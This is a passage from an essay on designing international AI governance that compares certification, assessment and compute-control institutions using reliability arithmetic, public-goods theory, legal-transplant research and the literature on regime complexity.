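| California's SB 53 | The developer, with enforcement by the state's attorney general | The law and the developer's own published safety framework | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
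| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An accredited private auditor | An international standard for managing AI | The company does not get the certificate, or loses it |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator who works with the company | Whether the company's controls operate as intended | The company's board committee is to ensure that it fixes the problem |

The government institutes do the work most like that of an aviation authority's engineers, because their staff test the models themselves. However, they cannot refuse to certify a model, and they depend on voluntary agreements with developers, which have caused disputes over access. A worrying test result can still lead a company to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards.

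The EU has the strongest legal powers in the table. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

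Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. Under its safety chapter, companies should use outside evaluators in many cases, unless they cannot find a qualified one. Meta refused to sign the code. The Act also includes a procedure that looks much more like product certification, with a conformity mark and sometimes an outside assessor, but it covers high-risk uses such as recruitment, and those duties do not yet apply.

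American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The weakness is that a developer largely writes the standard it must meet, so a company with a modest framework may find compliance easier than one that promised more.

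Private certification for AI already exists. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility and reviews risks. Cihon and colleagues found in a 2021 review that certification programmes neglected such processes. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the auditor does not determine whether a particular model is safe, so the certificate is like an airline's operator certificate without the separate certificate for its aircraft.

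The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for outside auditing but creates no legal requirement. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of oversight: internal controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, an internal team to check that the controls work, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports.

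Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's monitoring works as intended even if the company planned too little monitoring. The accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Until that happens, a company that ignores a bad audit risks only embarrassment and perhaps criticism from its board.

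A company that works with its own auditor may also prefer a lenient one. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors and described a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and issued Anthropic's ISO certificate, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but her question is still fair. The FAA at least oversaw Boeing's authorised staff, and foreign authorities could disagree with the FAA.

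Outside aviation, certification usually rests on accreditation. A national accreditation body checks the firms that issue certificates, and the international networks IAF and ILAC let countries accept one another's accredited results. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that these networks could support mutual recognition for AI but must first be extended to cover it. Progress so far is hard to measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether their accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement, and partly on whether they have AI cooperation agreements or market-access arrangements that cover AI services. A country could meet the first criterion even if its accreditation body had no experience with AI and had only dealt with areas such as food laboratories and factory management.

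## When does a combination keep the strengths of its parts?

Nuclear safeguards, IPCC assessments and aircraft certification each relied on conditions that AI mostly lacks, so some parts of a design that borrows from all three will probably fail. Whether the combined design makes up for those failures or compounds them depends mainly on whether its parts can replace one another or need one another to work.

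### Chains and back-ups

Suppose a design has three parts, and each works with probability 0.8, independently of the others. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how well any real institution performs.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that the design works |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts must work | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.51 |
| All three must work, and so must two links between them, at 0.9 each | 0.512 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.41 |
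| Any one part is enough | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) | 0.99 |
| Any one part is enough, but a single event can disable all three, with probability 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.992 | 0.79 |

If every part is necessary, a design that combines three fairly reliable institutions works only about half the time, and the links between them lower the odds further. If any one part is enough, the design fails only when all three fail at once, which happens 0.8% of the time.

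That last figure assumes that the parts fail for unrelated reasons. But a major state might leave all three institutions in the same week, and every back-up would then fail at once. If the chance of such an event is 20%, no number of back-ups can raise the figure above 0.8. The only remedies are to make the event less likely or to include a part that would survive it.

Shared causes of failure do less harm to chains. If that state's departure were the only thing that ever stopped the parts, each would still work 80% of the time, and so would a chain of all three, because the parts would always fail together.

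In a design that combines compute control, assessment and certification, some parts depend on others. The assessment identifies which abilities are dangerous, regulators turn its findings into a test, and compute records show which developers should take it. Without the assessment, regulators may test for the wrong things. Even with a sound assessment, they could fail to produce a good test. Ho and colleagues warned that reliable standards might be hard to establish if AI kept progressing at its 2023 pace.

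The same design also has back-ups. If chip records miss a large training run, it might still come to light when the developer applies for a certificate. Ho and colleagues also suggest that the AI shared through their proposed Collaborative could make the world more resilient to misused or misaligned systems, which would help if the other parts failed.

In a rough model of the mixture, either compute control or certification can stop a dangerous project, but both rely on the assessment to identify what to look for. If each part works independently with probability 0.8, the whole design works with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.77. Raising certification's probability to 0.9 brings this to 0.78, while raising the assessment's to 0.9 brings it to 0.86. A part that all the others depend on is therefore worth much more effort than a part with a substitute.

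The World Internet Conference recommends that the UN's scientific panel take a "guiding and coordinating role", which would increase that dependence. This might strengthen the links, but it would also spread the panel's mistakes further, and the panel has limited access to evidence held by companies.

How much each part applies also depends on the developer. A company that buys American chips and sells in Europe might face all three parts. Compute control and certification would barely affect someone who modifies a downloaded model at home.

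### Who is inside all three

Suppose there are ten developers. Compute control covers eight of them, certification covers seven, and six share enough evidence for the assessors to use. The three parts therefore miss two, three and four developers.

Suppose there are ten developers, and compute controls cover eight of them, certification covers seven, and assessors reach six. If each part misses different developers, they miss 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 between them, and all three cover only one. At most, all three cover six, which happens when certification and compute controls both cover the six that the assessors reach. So between one and six developers face the whole design, although each part covers most of the industry.

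| Developers covered by | Gaps spread out | Gaps concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 1 | 6 |
| Two parts | 9 | 1 |
| One part | 0 | 1 |
| No part | 0 | 2 |

A chain needs the concentrated pattern, because a developer that escapes one part escapes the whole design. Back-ups need the spread-out pattern, in which every developer faces at least two parts. A design that is partly a chain and partly back-ups needs both patterns but cannot fully have either.

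Adding institutions lowers the minimum number of developers that must face all of them. A fourth institution that covered eight developers would bring the total missed across the institutions to eleven, and there might then be no developer that faced all four.

The same developers probably tend to fall outside every part, since a developer that does not need foreign chips or customers has less reason to accept any of them. Counting developers also gives each one equal weight, but covering eight out of ten is poor protection if the other two include the most advanced laboratory.

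### Where to cut

The arithmetic assumes that a part still works after a designer has removed it from its original setting. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) offered a useful way to think about when this holds. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of subsystems with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them.

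Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between the rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, a few hours later each room has an even temperature, but one room may still be much warmer than another. After a few days the whole building is about equally warm. Simon concluded that in the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and that in the long run the others affect it only through their overall condition, such as the average temperature of the room next door.

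A designer who wants to borrow part of an institution should keep together the parts that depend on each other. ICAO's audits work together with the power of states to refuse foreign airlines, so copying the audits alone would lose some of their strength. The IPCC's methods look easier to copy separately, but the copy would lack the influence that the panel has through the climate convention.

The building example is also a reason for some caution about early results. Two new institutions may run side by side for a year without interfering with each other only because their effects have not yet had time to reach one another.

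Simon's parable of two watchmakers is about how to assemble a system in the first place. Each watch has 1,000 parts. Tempus builds his in one go, and a half-finished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones, so an interruption costs him only a few parts. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. (The exact calculation gives nearer 2,000, which makes no difference to poor Tempus.)

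Elections, wars and budget cuts interrupt the building of international institutions. A scientific panel can survive such interruptions because it can publish reports even if nobody ever sets up an inspectorate. The proposed Governance Organization and Collaborative might each need the other to be running already, in which case an interruption before both were in place could leave neither working.

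Simon claimed only that his theory might be relevant to other fields, and thought "application" too strong a word. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his view of social systems significantly incomplete because he never took up the later theory of complex adaptive systems, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from many actors adjusting to one another. This objection matters for AI governance, where two parts of a design can look independent on paper and still affect each other strongly, because the people they govern will look for ways around the rules. American export rules and foreign cloud services, for instance, had little to do with each other until Chinese companies could get round the rules by renting chips abroad.

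### Weakest links and best shots

Parts also differ in how their members' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good (something everyone can use once it exists) need not depend on total contributions. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the possibilities with a city's defences. If safety depends on the strength of one wall, every builder's work counts towards the total. If attackers will cross at the wall's lowest point, only the smallest effort counts (the weakest-link case). If there are several walls and only the highest matters, only the largest effort counts (the best-shot case).

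These cases give people different reasons to shirk. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest section, so each person matches the others until more work stops being worth it to them. The person with the least to gain relative to their costs sets the standard for everybody. In Varian's model of the total-effort and best-shot cases, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work, and the rest free ride.

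Varian finds that when the cost of effort differs between members, adding members makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort. It makes the system less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest link, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive.

Keeping a dangerous model's weights from spreading is close to a weakest-link problem, since one careless laboratory can undo the work of all the others. Discovering that a model is dangerous is closer to a best-shot problem, because one good evaluation is enough if the evaluators share it. An evaluation body could therefore be small and expert, but a body that protects weights needs to include every laboratory that has such a model. Admitting only the careful laboratories wouldn't solve the problem, because those outside can still leak the weights.

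Varian's remedies for the weakest-link case resemble certification. A good rule sets a standard of care and makes a party pay only if it fell below that standard. Making one party pay another whenever the system fails does not generally produce the right amount of effort. If one party moves first and the other can see what it did, both end up at the highest level of effort that the less willing of the two would accept. A large state that adopted strict rules early could therefore help others settle on a good standard, but could not lift them above that level.

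This has some experimental support. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* predicted that free riding would be least common in the weakest-link case and most common in the best-shot case, and the results strongly confirmed it. That is mildly encouraging for containment, though players in an experiment know the rules and the stakes, and governments often can't agree on either.

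Real cases usually lie between the extremes. A second-rate inspectorate lowers everyone's security but does not eliminate it, which is closer to the "weaker-link" goods that *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) models. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that for such goods, countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements that leave them better off than if they acted separately. But its model starts by assuming identical countries, and AI power is very unevenly distributed.

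### Good parts in a bad whole

So far we have treated each part as either working or failing. In a harder case, every part works as intended but the combination could still be worse.

*The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by Lipsey and Lancaster, describes a version of this in economics. An economy is efficient if it meets a whole set of conditions, but if it cannot meet one of them, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. For example, breaking up a monopoly that pollutes removes one fault, but the new competitors may produce more and so pollute more.

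The same could happen to a combined design. Suppose that governments certify AI services strictly but have no rule for models that anyone can download. A developer that expects to fail certification might then release the model's weights for free. Even though certification had worked as planned, a dangerous model would be harder to control than if it had stayed on the developer's servers. It is unclear whether developers would do this, and most have commercial reasons not to give their best models away.

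*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* gives some support for applying the theorem outside economics. It separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and argues that the theorem applies even to the choice of moral and political principles. Others think the theorem is hardly useful even in economics. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, it works in theory but cannot advance the analysis of public issues, which calls for plausible reasoning, not proofs.

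That criticism is partly right. The theorem shows only that adding a good part might make things worse, so it would be a poor reason to reject every partial improvement. But it does mean that one more proven component doesn't necessarily make a design better.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a constitutional scholar, argued in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) that governance checklists do not work. Her main example was Hungary, whose government introduced a new constitution after winning a large majority in 2010. When critics objected to a provision, the government could often name a respectable democracy that had something similar. Each provision might pass inspection by itself, so a reviewer with a checklist of institutions would have ticked nearly every box, but together the provisions removed most of the checks on the ruling party.

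Checklists have other critics. *Rethinking Europe's "Rule of Law" and Enlargement Agenda* (Nicolaidis and Kleinfeld, 2012) describes the European Union's way of judging candidate countries as an "anatomical method" that focuses on whether the right laws and institutions exist, and calls for a radical overhaul. Scheppele says in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* that the consultants who advise on new constitutions pay lip service to designing each one for its time and place. She counts at least five UN departments that help draft them.

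The Hungarian comparison is limited because the government wanted the result it got. Most people who propose combined designs for AI want them to work, but some of the governments and companies that would negotiate the details have reasons to prefer a weak regime. They could defend each weak clause by naming a precedent. A developer might accept audits "as in aviation" by an auditor it chooses, along with the confidentiality that the IAEA gives states. Both terms have some basis in the precedents, but together they could prevent anyone outside the company from seeing a bad result.

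However, Scheppele's argument gives no clear way to tell a monster from an ordinary mixture. *European Frankenstein Constitutionalism* (2024) applies the label to decisions in which the EU's own court interpreted the Union's founding values. If the label fits both Hungary's government and that court, it does not by itself tell us much about whether a combination is sound. The argument still supports testing the whole design against a specific bad outcome, for example by asking who would find out if a company hid a dangerous test result, and who could then act.

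### What happened to borrowed law

Countries have copied one another's laws for centuries, so there is some evidence about what happens to institutions when they move. The most useful study here is Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard's *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001). They examined whether the way 49 countries received their legal systems in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries helped to explain how well their legal institutions worked in the 1980s and 1990s.

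They classed ten countries, including France, Germany, England and the United States, as "origins" that had developed their legal order largely by themselves. The other 39 were "transplants". A transplant counted as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. Eleven transplants met at least one test and 28 met neither.

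To measure how well the law worked, Berkowitz and colleagues combined five survey scores from 1980 to 1995, covering the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. They then compared the groups, allowing for each country's legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and OECD membership.

Unreceptive transplants scored about 0.7 of a standard deviation lower than the others, a large gap. Receptive transplants' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the origins. With a different set of scores from 1997–98, the gap was about 0.87 of a standard deviation. The results held when the researchers reclassified doubtful cases, such as Mexico, Spain and the United States.

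Berkowitz and colleagues attribute the gap to demand for the law. People use a law if it makes sense where they live, and then they want courts that can apply it. If the law does not make sense there, they avoid it, and judges get little practice with it. The wording of the laws does not explain the gap, because receptive and unreceptive countries gave shareholders and creditors similar protection on paper, and any differences could easily have arisen by chance.

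Argentina drew on Spanish, Portuguese, Brazilian, Dutch and French law, and Berkowitz and colleagues judged it receptive to the law it borrowed. Greece mixed French, German and Austrian law, and Turkey took first French and then Swiss law, but the researchers judged both unreceptive. They did not test whether borrowing from several sources helps or hurts. Three cases prove little, but they suggest that mixing sources did not by itself determine whether a country was receptive.

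Supporters of a combined design can reply that nobody proposes to copy the IAEA or ICAO unchanged. Designers would adapt each part, and the study seems to support this approach, since adapted law did about as well as home-grown law. Japan is the best example. It reorganised its courts in the 1870s and let judges bring in Western rules gradually. It drafted codes on the French model, then changed to a mainly German one, and left room for local custom.

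The case for adaptation by itself rests on very few countries. Only six of the eleven receptive countries (Argentina, Chile, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands) had adapted the law, and two of those, Italy and the Netherlands, were already familiar with it. The other five qualified as receptive through familiarity alone. The main results do not separate the effect of adaptation from that of familiarity.

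Countries that adapted well may already have had better lawyers and officials, in which case adaptation would be partly a sign of a capable state and not the cause of one. OECD membership makes the two explanations harder to separate, because 18 of the 21 origins and receptive transplants were members, compared with only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants. Hong Kong and Singapore are exceptions to the pattern, since the study counts them as unreceptive but both have had effective courts for decades.

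Adapting a borrowed rule also requires knowing why it should be changed. When Colombia copied Spain's 1829 commercial code, it removed the requirement that the state approve new corporations, apparently without considering what this would do. Later in the century it restored the requirement by copying Chile, after most other countries had relaxed it. Japan, by contrast, knew why it was departing from its models.

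People designing AI governance are in some ways worse placed than a country importing a commercial code, which already has merchants, courts and customs to fit the code to. Frontier AI has a short history and few settled practices, so it is harder to say what a borrowed inspection system should fit. It may be easier to make the system familiar. Software companies already know security audits, for example, so engineers would recognise the requirements of an inspectorate that started from those.

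Berkowitz and colleagues, who called for more research, cautiously suggested that a country should borrow laws from a place with a similar legal heritage, or else spend substantially on legal information and training before adopting them. Governments could take the second approach to AI without waiting for a treaty, starting by training the people who would run the inspections and read the assessments.

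## What has happened where several institutions share one problem?

The countries that Berkowitz and colleagues studied each imported foreign law into its own legal system, where a legislature or a high court could settle any clash. International bodies for AI would have no higher authority to settle clashes between them. Political scientists have studied this situation for about twenty years, in fields from trade to refugees, and they disagree about whether overlapping institutions help or hinder cooperation. More recently, they have tried to identify when overlap helps and when it hinders, which is more useful to people designing institutions.

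### Five sets of rules for one seed

Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), coined the term "regime complex" while studying the rules on seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. For most of history, people treated these as common property that anyone with a sample could use. From the 1970s, biotechnology made them more valuable. Companies wanted patents on the crops and drugs they developed, while developing countries wanted a share of the profits and control over the wild plants the companies started from.

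| Rules or body | Who dominated it | What it did about ownership |
|---|---|---|
| UPOV, a 1961 convention on new plant varieties | Plant breeders | Gave breeders rights over varieties they had bred |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Agriculture ministries | Declared all plant genetic resources common heritage in 1983, then recognised national sovereignty over them in 1991 |
| CGIAR, a network of crop research centres | The centres themselves | Kept gene banks that supplied samples for breeding |
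| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1992 | Environment ministries | Let states control access and called for sharing the benefits |
| TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, 1994 | Trade negotiators and patent lawyers | Required countries to protect new plant varieties |

Governments negotiated the rules of the biodiversity convention and the World Trade Organization (WTO) separately. Broadly the same states belonged to both, but different ministries represented them in each, so a government could in effect hold two positions at once. The rules they wrote partly undercut one another.

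Contradictions within one institution rarely lasted, but those between institutions were much harder to remove. Eight industrialised countries refused to endorse all of the FAO's 1983 declaration, so in 1989 its members adopted an interpretation vague enough for most of them to accept. Two years later, when developing countries had come to see ownership as a source of income, the members reversed the declaration's principle. Reconciling the FAO's rules with the biodiversity convention and TRIPS required a new treaty, which the FAO did not produce until 2002.

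Raustiala and Victor conclude that inconsistencies collect at the "joints" between regimes. Each set of talks has its own timetable and officials, and international law does not rank the resulting agreements. The WTO and the biodiversity convention are legally equal, though the WTO may have more political weight. Negotiators who foresee a conflict often add a savings clause, which marks the boundary between a new agreement and older ones, or write a rule so broadly that each country can interpret it differently. The TRIPS negotiators, for example, let countries protect plant varieties either by patents or by some other "effective" system, which they did not define. They planned a review for 1998, but it had barely begun by the end of 2003.

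Vague rules were most common when negotiators had to settle many issues by a public deadline, because nobody would delay a world trade round over seeds. The FAO's narrower talks could pause until the main parties agreed. This is a slight problem for AI, since governments make many of their AI agreements at summits, which also have public deadlines.

### Shopping, shifting and flexibility

Alter and Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), describe how governments exploit overlaps between institutions. The simplest tactic is forum shopping, in which a government chooses the body where it expects to win a particular decision. Regime shifting is more ambitious, because the government uses another body to change the rules of the whole field. A government can also deliberately create a rule that contradicts an existing one, so that it can choose which to follow. Raustiala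 and Victor call this strategic inconsistency.

Governments have used these tactics for quite different ends. Developing countries that had lost the argument over medicine patents at the WTO turned to more sympathetic bodies, such as the World Health Organization, and used the statements they obtained there to negotiate exceptions at the WTO. European governments set up separate talks on migration, which helped them keep potential refugees away from their territory and so avoid their duties under refugee law.

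Overlap also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which institution is responsible for a failure. Competition between institutions can waste effort too. Judith Kelley, whose work Alter and Meunier introduce, found that rival election monitors concentrated on capital cities, where the press was, instead of spreading into the countryside. Governments picked friendly monitors and used conflicting reports to defend suspect elections.

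But Kelley also found that having several monitors brought in more resources and offered a way round deadlock in any one organisation. She suggests that fewer governments might have let monitors in if the UN had become the main one. Another contributor, Christina Davis, suspects that real opportunities for forum shopping are rarer than scholars think.

The best-known argument for loose arrangements concerns the climate. In 2011 Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that the scattered climate institutions were more flexible and adaptable than one comprehensive regime would be. *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (Henning and Pratt, 2020) reports that Keohane and Victor advised activists to make the existing institutions fairer and sounder, even if they stayed fragmented. The argument has some force because climate change is many problems, and a partnership on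 hydrogen fuel does not need the same members as a fund for poor countries.

Pratt (2018) points out in *Race to the Bottom?* that optimists and pessimists often measure different things, such as conflicting rules, flexibility or legitimacy. He proposes measuring how much the institutions change states' policies. That is a demanding test for the climate institutions, since Henning and Pratt describe the cuts in emissions as patchy at best. This record does not refute Keohane and Victor, because a single climate institution might have achieved even less.

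Alter and Meunier expect complexity to make little difference where governments agree, because governments can then quickly remove any contradictions between their agreements. It matters where governments disagree, and they are also more likely to build overlapping institutions when they disagree. Bad results where institutions overlap may therefore come partly from the disagreement and not only from the overlap.

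### Dividing the work

Johnson and Urpelainen, whose 2012 theory Henning and Pratt summarise, explain why states merge some regimes and keep others apart. If progress on one part of a problem also helps with another, states can keep the two regimes separate without losing anything. If progress on one part harms the other, they have to integrate the regimes to get the benefits of cooperation. In their example, protecting the ozone layer can make global warming worse.

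On this theory, states would probably deal with access to AI and control of its misuse together, because the two goals conflict. The theory predicts what states will choose, but not how long they will take.

Gehring and Faude are more hopeful about keeping institutions separate. In their 2014 account, also summarised by Henning and Pratt, institutions and their members lose when conflicts over authority get in the way of a public good they want, so they adjust what each institution does until a division of labour emerges. The WTO, the FAO and the World Health Organization came to divide the work this way on trade in genetically modified crops and on patents that affect public health. Gehring and Faude expect each institution to take its own sector where the main states are evenly matched, and the institutions to keep governing the issue jointly where power is uneven.

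Abbott, Green and Keohane argued in 2016 that competition drives organisations run by governments to expand until they fill their field, which increases overlap, while private organisations look for narrower specialities. Someone designing AI governance might therefore trust a private auditor more than a UN agency to keep to its own job, although private auditors have other weaknesses.

### Rank and specialisation

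Henning and Pratt combine these ideas by describing every regime complex along two dimensions. Hierarchy is how far some institutions accept others' right to make definitive rules. In trade talks, for example, governments handed food safety standards to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the FAO and the World Health Organization. Differentiation is how far institutions do different jobs. Each can be high or low regardless of the other, so there are four combinations.

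| Type of complex | Conflicting rules and forum shopping | Collaboration | Compliance | What dissatisfied states do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, different jobs | Low | Intermediate | Strong | Little, so the system stagnates |
| Hierarchy, similar jobs | Intermediate | High | Intermediate | Move issues to another institution |
| No hierarchy, different jobs | Intermediate | Low | Intermediate | Create a new institution |
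| No hierarchy, similar jobs | High | Occasional | Weak | Move issues or create a new institution |

A combined design gives its institutions different jobs. Unless states also agreed on how to rank the institutions, Henning and Pratt would expect moderate compliance and little collaboration. The lack of collaboration would matter a great deal if an inspectorate needed an assessment body to tell it what to look for, but not much if the institutions were back-ups for one another. Specialisation stops governments from playing institutions off against each other, but it also gives each institution less reason to communicate with the others.

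Hierarchy also has drawbacks. If governments fall out inside the leading institution, the whole field may stall. Specialised institutions may drift away from what their members want, because the members have no alternative institution.

Henning and Pratt apply the scheme to financial regulation, climate change, development lending, crisis lending in the euro area, and biodiversity, and report that the outcomes generally match their expectations. Finance is their example of a hierarchy in which institutions do different jobs. More than twenty bodies set standards for banks, insurers, accountants and others. In 2009 the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board and asked it to arbitrate where their responsibilities overlapped. Forum shopping is fairly rare, and emerging economies have not set up rival bodies even though they would like more influence in the existing ones.

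Climate policy has many specialised institutions but no hierarchy among them. By one count, 80 institutions were near the centre of the field in 2015, most of them narrow in subject or region. The UN climate convention could have become the umbrella organisation for them, but the main emitters did not want it to. When policies clash, no central institution resolves the conflict, although specialisation and some mediation by the institutions' staff limit the damage.

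Making other institutions more like the financial ones might not produce the same results. Henning and Pratt also argue that an institution gains authority more easily when states share its basic goals, so agreement could produce both the hierarchy and the good results. They acknowledge that international banking standards leave a lot to national discretion, and rules are easier to keep coherent when they require less. The two cases are evidence that hierarchy and compliance go together, but much weaker evidence that appointing a lead institution for AI would make governments comply.

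### Lax rivals and strict rivals

Pratt's model makes it clearer why overlap can help or harm. Suppose each state has a policy level it would choose on its own, from 0 (loosest) to 1 (strictest). An institution sets a minimum standard, and a state that meets it gains a benefit such as a loan, market access or a better reputation. Raising its policy above the level it would choose reduces the state's payoff by the size of the increase. A state complies if the benefit exceeds this loss, and if several institutions set standards, it chooses the one that leaves it best off.

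The table shows three imaginary states. The original institution requires a standard of 0.7 and offers a benefit of 0.3. A lax rival offers the same benefit for a standard of 0.5. A strict rival requires a standard of 0.9 but offers a benefit of 0.55.

| State | Level it prefers | Increase with the original only | Increase with a lax rival added | Increase with a strict rival added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
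| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The lax rival lets A and B get the benefit without changing anything. The strict rival leads them to improve further, because its approval is worth more. Pratt calls institutions like the strict rival vertically differentiated, and he argues that adding them can deepen cooperation, while adding interchangeable ones generally weakens it.

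State C, however, ignored the original institution but was willing to meet the lax one's requirements, so the lax institution made up for some of the loss it had caused. With enough states like C, a lax institution could raise the total, so the general result depends on how many reluctant states there are and how reluctant they are. Similarly, a modest AI certification standard might bring in countries that would never accept a strict one, but it might also give willing countries an excuse to do less.

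Pratt tested the theory on election monitoring and development banks. Strict election monitors send a more convincing signal than lenient ones, and the creation of overlapping monitoring organisations was associated with deeper policy changes. This supports the optimistic half of the theory. Development banks offer much the same thing (loans), and overlap among them had no discernible effect on borrowers' policies. This only weakly supports the other half, because Pratt had expected overlap to do harm as governments shopped for the easiest loan conditions.

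The election result is also in tension with Kelley's account of governments choosing friendly monitors. Both could be true if voters and foreign donors can usually tell serious monitors from friendly ones, and the friendly ones convince only people who already want to believe them. Similarly, a strict AI certifier gains from competition only if customers or governments can see that its approval means more, which is harder when few people can judge an AI evaluation.

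### Conflicts by design and by accident

Most of this research consists of case studies of fields that the researcher already knew to be interesting. In *Managing regime complexity* (2021), Fuß, Kreuder-Sonnen and colleagues tried to look beyond such fields by assembling a dataset of 78 "interface conflicts" that began between 1970 and 2018. They counted a case only if two parties took incompatible positions and each relied on a norm from a different institution. In the dispute over whaling, for example, Japan appeals to food sovereignty and its opponents appeal to the protection of endangered species.

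This definition leaves out overlaps that only outsiders see as conflicts. Many observers expected the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched, to clash with the World Bank, but the parties involved seem to treat the two as complementary.

Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn (2025), in *The complex effects of regime complexity*, then ran a cluster analysis, which groups cases by similarity, on 77 such conflicts. They distinguish conflicts by origin. A non-instrumental conflict is a side effect of specialisation, in which a new event leads institutions with different jobs to respond in incompatible ways. Because nobody intended the conflict, the parties are likely to handle it cooperatively, and the institutions may become better integrated. An instrumental conflict is one that somebody created to set one rule against another for political advantage. In these cases, they expect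 the parties to cooperate less and the institutions to drift apart.

The analysis produced benign, malign and hybrid clusters, and the researchers then did a case study of each type. Clustering can show that certain features occur together, but not that motives caused the outcomes, so evidence for causation has to come from the case studies. The hybrid cluster suggests that an institution's origin does not fully determine its outcome.

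Cooperation between states does not always strengthen the international order, as one case in the earlier dataset shows. From 1997 the European Union tested genetically modified foods before letting them in, citing the precautionary principle, and the United States, Canada and Argentina objected that this broke WTO law. Both sides followed the WTO's procedures, so Fuß and colleagues classed their behaviour as cooperative. The WTO ruled against Europe in 2006. The parties then settled the dispute in a political deal outside the formal institutions, which the researchers judged to have weakened the international order.

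Deliberately creating a rival institution can also do some good. Fuß and colleagues count the International Renewable Energy Agency as an intentional challenge to the older International Energy Agency, which had focused on oil and other fossil fuels. Its founders fragmented energy governance, but many people would think that worthwhile to get an agency that promotes renewables.

Nobody knows how many such conflicts there have been, so these 78 cases cannot show how common each type is. More than half of them came from a review of academic literature, which probably favours famous disputes. Two coders working independently on five of the cases agreed on 84% of their judgements, which is respectable but leaves some room for error in a small dataset.

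The broader finding is still plausible. In *After Fragmentation*, Zürn and Kreuder-Sonnen (2020) had already argued that the effects of overlapping institutions depend on whether and how people coordinate them. The later study adds that it helps to ask why someone cites a rival rule. If a safety institute and a trade body disagree about an AI test because they have different jobs, a joint committee could resolve the disagreement. But if a government set up a body to contradict the institute, the committee would probably achieve little.

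### A gap between ozone and climate

Institutions can also leave gaps even when their rules do not conflict. Two climate cases show how long such gaps can last, and both involve regimes that AI proposals draw on.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, with its precise rules and timetables, led manufacturers to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone. Many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) for refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but the most common one traps more than a thousand times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

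Nobody neglected their official duties. The ozone treaty's members had the tools to control the industry, but their job was to protect ozone. Climate negotiators had a reason to act but weaker tools. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited each richer country's total emissions of a group of gases that included HFCs, so a country could meet its target by cutting other gases instead. Developing countries had no targets.

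The climate regime created an incentive that worked against the ozone treaty. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that damages ozone, also produce an HFC that is a very powerful greenhouse gas as a by-product. Kyoto's offset scheme gave factories in developing countries credits for destroying this HFC. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant, and some factories appear to have made extra refrigerant to earn them. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

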